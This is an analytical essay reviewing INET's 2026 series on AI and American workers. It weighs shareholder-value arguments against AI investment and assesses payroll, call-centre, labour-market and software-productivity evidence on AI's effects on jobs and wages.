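The institute's main historical evidence comes from the late 1990s, when productivity growth accelerated as the internet spread, unemployment fell very low, and most workers got healthy raises. This seems to conflict with Part 1, which treats those same years as the triumph of shareholder value. Both accounts can be true, since the wage share can fall while pay rises. But if workers could win good raises at the height of a stock market boom, their bargaining position probably mattered more than what their employers believed. Lazonick explains why executives want to hold pay down, though most employers have always had some reason to, and the institute explains why they can.

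The institute draws on the economist Samuel Bowles, who argued that employers can get effort from workers either by watching them closely or by paying them enough that they fear losing the job. If software makes watching workers cheaper, employers have less need to pay them well. The tracking systems that Garbellini's metalworkers described could therefore hold down wages even at a company under no pressure from shareholders.

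### Buybacks and data centres

AI is a difficult case for the view that buybacks leave companies too little to invest. By the end of 2025, big technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on AI chips and data centres, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). The ten largest non-financial repurchasers of 2024, among them Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent an average of $29.8 billion on buybacks that year. The sums aren't strictly comparable, but companies that invest this much are not simply giving their cash to shareholders.

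Lazonick could answer that buying chips is different from investing in people. In his theory, companies should invest in what their employees can learn and do together, and a data centre may let a company employ fewer of them. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If large buybacks and large investments both show that a company neglects its workers, neither can be evidence against the theory.

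The available figures do not show a general switch from buybacks to data centres. Apple's buybacks fell only slightly, from $95 billion in 2024 to $91 billion in 2025, but Apple is a poor test because it has held back from the AI race. Lazonick lists AI among the things it should have spent the money on. Payouts worldwide seem to be rising. Godfrey (2026), in *Capitalism is eating itself*, a campaign group's newsletter, reports that the 1,500 largest listed companies paid out $2.18 trillion in dividends and buybacks in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. This would mean the pace had more than doubled in a year, and her source is a LinkedIn post, so the comparison needs checking.

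Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to the companies building data centres, has been able to do both. AllMind AI's *Did Nvidia Make a $40 Billion Mistake in Fiscal 2026?*, a machine-made summary, puts its buybacks for the year at just over $40 billion, a third of its net income and 6.6 times its capital spending. The second ratio is less alarming than it sounds because Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, so research matters more to it than buildings. Nvidia also put more than $70 billion into the shares of partners and customers in the same year, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Critics call some of these deals circular, since the customers can use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. According to the summary of the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *NVIDIA's $150-Billion Protection Payoff*, the system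 behind Nvidia's plan to buy back $150 billion of shares starves productive investment. That is hard to reconcile with how much Nvidia has been spending, although whether it spends the money well is an open question.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would be a better test, because they buy back shares on a large scale and also build data centres. Lazonick's long series includes none of them, since none was on the stock market in 1981. The test would compare their buybacks, capital spending, headcount and pay before and during the boom, but Part 1 does not include that comparison. Staff cuts alone would prove little, since a company might lay people off because software now does their work, because it needs cash for chips, or because it hopes investors will reward it. Only the last reason clearly fits Lazonick's argument.

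Other critics of the industry connect these motives. In *What Happened to Silicon Valley?*, O'Reilly (2026) also traces the AI boom to shareholder capitalism, along with monopoly ambitions and hype, though he puts more hope in open and interoperable technology than in buyback rules. In *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) argue that the future the industry promises depends on automating jobs and displacing workers. If investors believe that promise, a company can raise its share price by spending on data centres now and cutting wages later. Shareholder value would then be driving the investment, and workers would not benefit from a fall in buybacks.

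## The 2026 series and the evidence on jobs

The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) describes "AI and the Future of the American Worker" as a series about what AI is doing to "labor, power, and the meaning of work". The August essays built on Lazonick's research deal with power inside companies. Parramore's September article on education is about the children those companies will be hiring in ten or twenty years. In its summary of the article, INET describes whether children "have the security to learn to begin with" as a more pressing question than AI in the classroom, the subject of most of the debate.

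This works as a reply to the common promise that displaced workers will simply learn new skills, since people who are struggling to get by find it harder to learn. But it would be just as true without generative AI. It also comes too late for people in their early twenties who can't find a first job, and the newest employment data are mostly about them.

Parramore published *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* on 9 November, just after the midterm elections. INET does not label it as part of the series, but it covers a related subject. According to its summary, the elections exposed growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision of the future, and Democrats must now choose between challenging the industry and offering it a more palatable way forward. Common Dreams had reported before the vote, in *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026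 Midterms* (2026), that both parties were attacking data centres and the AI industry's influence, so Republicans face the same choice. People can also be hostile to the industry for reasons other than fear for jobs, such as the effect of a data centre on their electricity bill.

In October Parramore wrote about burger chains in *Wall Street is Coming for Your Burger*. According to its summary, the drive for fatter profits has led to higher prices, lower quality and tougher conditions for workers. This explanation does not involve AI, which fits what she and Lazonick have argued all along, that owners matter more than machines. But if she expects workers to do badly under such owners with or without AI, bad outcomes for workers are weak evidence about AI's effects.

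### Executives who expect job losses

Silicon Valley is less cheerful about AI than INET suggests when it attributes a promise of abundance to the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Out of Office* (Rashkovan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that some areas of work will be "totally, totally gone", and the company's former technology chief, Mira Murati, as suggesting that some of the jobs AI eliminates "shouldn't have been there in the first place".

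On the number of jobs, then, the head of a leading AI company is gloomier than either of Parramore's main interviewees.

Other people in the industry disagree with Amodei. *The Future of Work Is a Liminal Space*, from the pro-market think tank AEI, reports that LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman expects AI to transform jobs more than destroy them. In interviews for the technology newsletter Platformer, Aaron Levie of the software company Box argued that the "last mile" of human work will resist automation, and James Manyika of Google explained why a task is much easier to automate than a whole job. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, the guest in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, also isn't worried about a new class of permanently idle Americans, but she still wants the government to repair the safety net.

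All these executives have something to sell, so their forecasts are poor evidence in either direction. Warning that AI will replace office workers implies that the product is powerful, while reassurance helps a company whose customers don't want to frighten their staff. But the warnings are public, so Parramore can't treat displacement as something the industry hides. Her stronger objections are to Murati's attitude that losing a job may be no great loss, and to the assumption that the gains will reach the people who lose out.

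Layoff announcements are not much better evidence. AEI notes that several large technology companies announced cuts after Amodei's warning and gave AI as the reason. But a company that hired too many people in 2021 would also have a strong motive to blame AI. In a December 2025 *Harvard Business Review* survey, which Rashkovan cites, 90% of executives said that their organisations were getting moderate or great value from AI. Yet the *Review* headlined its article on the survey *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*. If that is right, some people have already lost their jobs because of what employers expect AI to do, and layoffs will overstate what it can do now.

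### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are better evidence than executives' statements because they show whom companies employ. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure, the economists' term for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, and tracked employment by workers' age. Software development and customer service rank high in exposure, while home health care ranks low.

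For workers aged 22 to 25, the August 2025 version found a 13% relative decline in employment in the most exposed occupations since late 2022. A revision in November put it at 16%. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Pay hardly changed, so employers adjusted by employing fewer young people. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and were much less visible where people mostly use it for help with tasks.

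A relative decline is easy to misread as an absolute one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers had 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. The exposed group shrinks to 94 while the other grows to 112. Since 94/112 is about 0.84, the relative decline is 16%, though only six exposed jobs have gone. The real figures were similar. In the August version, the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6%. A photo caption in Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) puts the fall in this group's employment at "16 percent in just over a year". If that figure comes from the November revision, the caption presents a relative decline over almost three years as an absolute fall in just over one.

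The economists compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month. If high interest rates make a company cut back everywhere, both groups shrink and the comparison removes the effect. It doesn't remove effects specific to exposed occupations. For example, technology companies overhired programmers during the pandemic and later corrected this, and companies can move junior office work abroad. The pattern remained when the economists left out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The data don't show whether a given employer had adopted AI. I would be surprised if AI explained none of the decline, but the study can't show how much it explains.

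The age pattern in the payroll data fits poorly with earlier experiments on AI assistants, which seemed to make novices better value for employers. Employers instead kept their experienced workers. One explanation is that AI does the novice's work outright, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. In the office jobs where AI has spread fastest, inexperienced workers are the ones losing out, so Garbellini's fear that experience would lose its value has not come true there so far.

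Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, ran into the same problem in his own profession. He had told a journalist that, if he ran the council today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working toward them. The reaction was mostly hostile. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) defends the remark and asks what happens to the people who learn by doing that work. He worries about "certain pockets of the labor market" rather than the labour market as a whole, and links to the Stanford team's August 2026 update.

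His question fits Lazonick's theory better than anything in the August essays. Training a junior employee costs money now, while the benefit comes years later, possibly to a competitor. A company focused mainly on this year's earnings per share has a reason to let AI do the junior work and to hire experienced people trained elsewhere. If every company does this, nobody trains junior workers. But private firms and public bodies with no share price face much of the same temptation, so a fair test of Lazonick's view would compare their junior hiring with that of listed companies.

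### Call centres

Customer support is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, and its employment has fallen overall as well as among young workers. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

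These figures can show only that the decline coincided with the adoption of chatbots. They don't compare call centres that adopted chatbots with call centres that didn't, and customers were already moving to websites and apps. The decline is also uneven across countries. *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026 that contact centres and related firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association there. Companies in rich countries may be automating some of the work and sending more of the rest there.

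Even so, the fall of 5.3% suggests that many call centres still make little use of AI, or that customers are bringing them more problems than before. In the 2023 call-centre study that Garbellini criticised, agents with an AI assistant solved 14% more problems an hour. If every agent in the world had that assistant and the number of problems stayed the same, employers would need about 12% fewer hours of work, because 1/1.14 is 0.88. Chatbots that answer customers without an agent should cut the hours further.

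Revelio also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This is what Autor predicted for translators. It supports Parramore's decision to ask about the quality of jobs as well as their number, since total employment does not fall when someone moves from a call centre to a worse-paid shop job.

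### Why total employment can hold up

Martha Gimbel and colleagues, of the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, found no discernible disruption across the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. For *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), they measured how far the mix of occupations had moved from its starting point. If *s* is an occupation's share of all workers, the measure is

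*D* = ½ Σ |*s*(now) − *s*(start)|,

added up over all occupations. It gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If clerks fall from 30% of workers to 28% and nurses rise from 10% to 12%, *D* is 2%. The mix had changed slightly faster than it did when the internet spread, but the change had begun before ChatGPT came out.

A Danish study reached a similar result using a different method. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. AI chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the economists found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

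Neither result contradicts the Stanford one. Suppose, again using invented round numbers, that 8% of all workers are between 22 and 25 and a fifth of those are in the most exposed jobs, which makes them 1.6% of the workforce. If 16% of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by about a quarter of one percent, which is easy to miss in a labour market where millions of people change jobs every month. Gimbel's measure doesn't separate workers by age. It also can't detect Garbellini's deskilling, because an operator who now only scans barcodes still counts as an operator.

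Both studies also describe the labour market of 2025 or earlier, and AI has become far more capable since. They are good evidence that ChatGPT had not already caused mass unemployment, but weak evidence about what will happen in 2027. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the research group Equitable Growth in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no reason to wait. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames weak pay on employers' power, not technology. It could be right about the past forty years and still underestimate what AI will do to people entering work now.

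### More code, fewer results

Programmers use AI more heavily than almost anyone, so they are a good group to study for productivity gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the code was not obviously worse.

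But the company had ordered the doubling, and developers who have to submit twice as many changes can submit smaller ones. The study therefore can't fully separate what AI made possible from what management demanded. People also have to review the changes, and the study's title suggests that they struggle to keep up. Garbellini's metalworkers similarly had to match the pace of their machines.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

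We would expect this gap if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. (The 36 is invented and chosen to fit the gap.) An increase of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast, so the 36 hours shrink to about 13. The release now takes 77 hours, and the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would stop at about 56% unless the other work also got faster.

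The flat downloads matter more for jobs, because they suggest that demand has not kept up with productivity. But downloads are an imperfect measure of demand, because much of what programmers write runs inside companies and is never downloaded.

### Storm's objection

These results appear to support Servaas Storm, the INET economist who expects the AI boom to disappoint. In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), he argued that large language models had already peaked, that more chips and data centres would bring rapidly diminishing returns, and that the bubble was about to burst. INET's series is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that AI is powerful enough to greatly strengthen employers.

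Storm was wrong about the peak. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Practical work has changed too. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex (November 2026), describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines of code, in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of it by directing AI agents. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

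His prediction about productivity across the economy has held up better. Rewriting a program is unusually well suited to AI, because the old version shows exactly what the new one should do. The figures from Demirer and colleagues also show that much of a gain can disappear before it reaches a customer. The bubble is a separate matter, because investors can overpay for a technology that works, as they did with the internet in 1999.

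The series is also compatible with Storm's view of productivity. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace people but not to make anyone much richer. If a worker costs $30 an hour and software does the same work for $29, the employer has a reason to switch. The worker then loses $30 an hour, but the employer saves only $1. Automation of this kind would produce both outcomes INET describes, disappointing growth and workers in a weaker position.

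It may not stay so-so for long. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $29 would fall to about $2.20 after a year, and the saving would grow from $1 to almost $28 an hour. Companies may spend part of that on better models, and plenty of work will be hard to automate for other reasons. But where companies do save the money, Storm's objection is no longer persuasive, and customers, shareholders and the remaining workers would compete for the $28 an hour.
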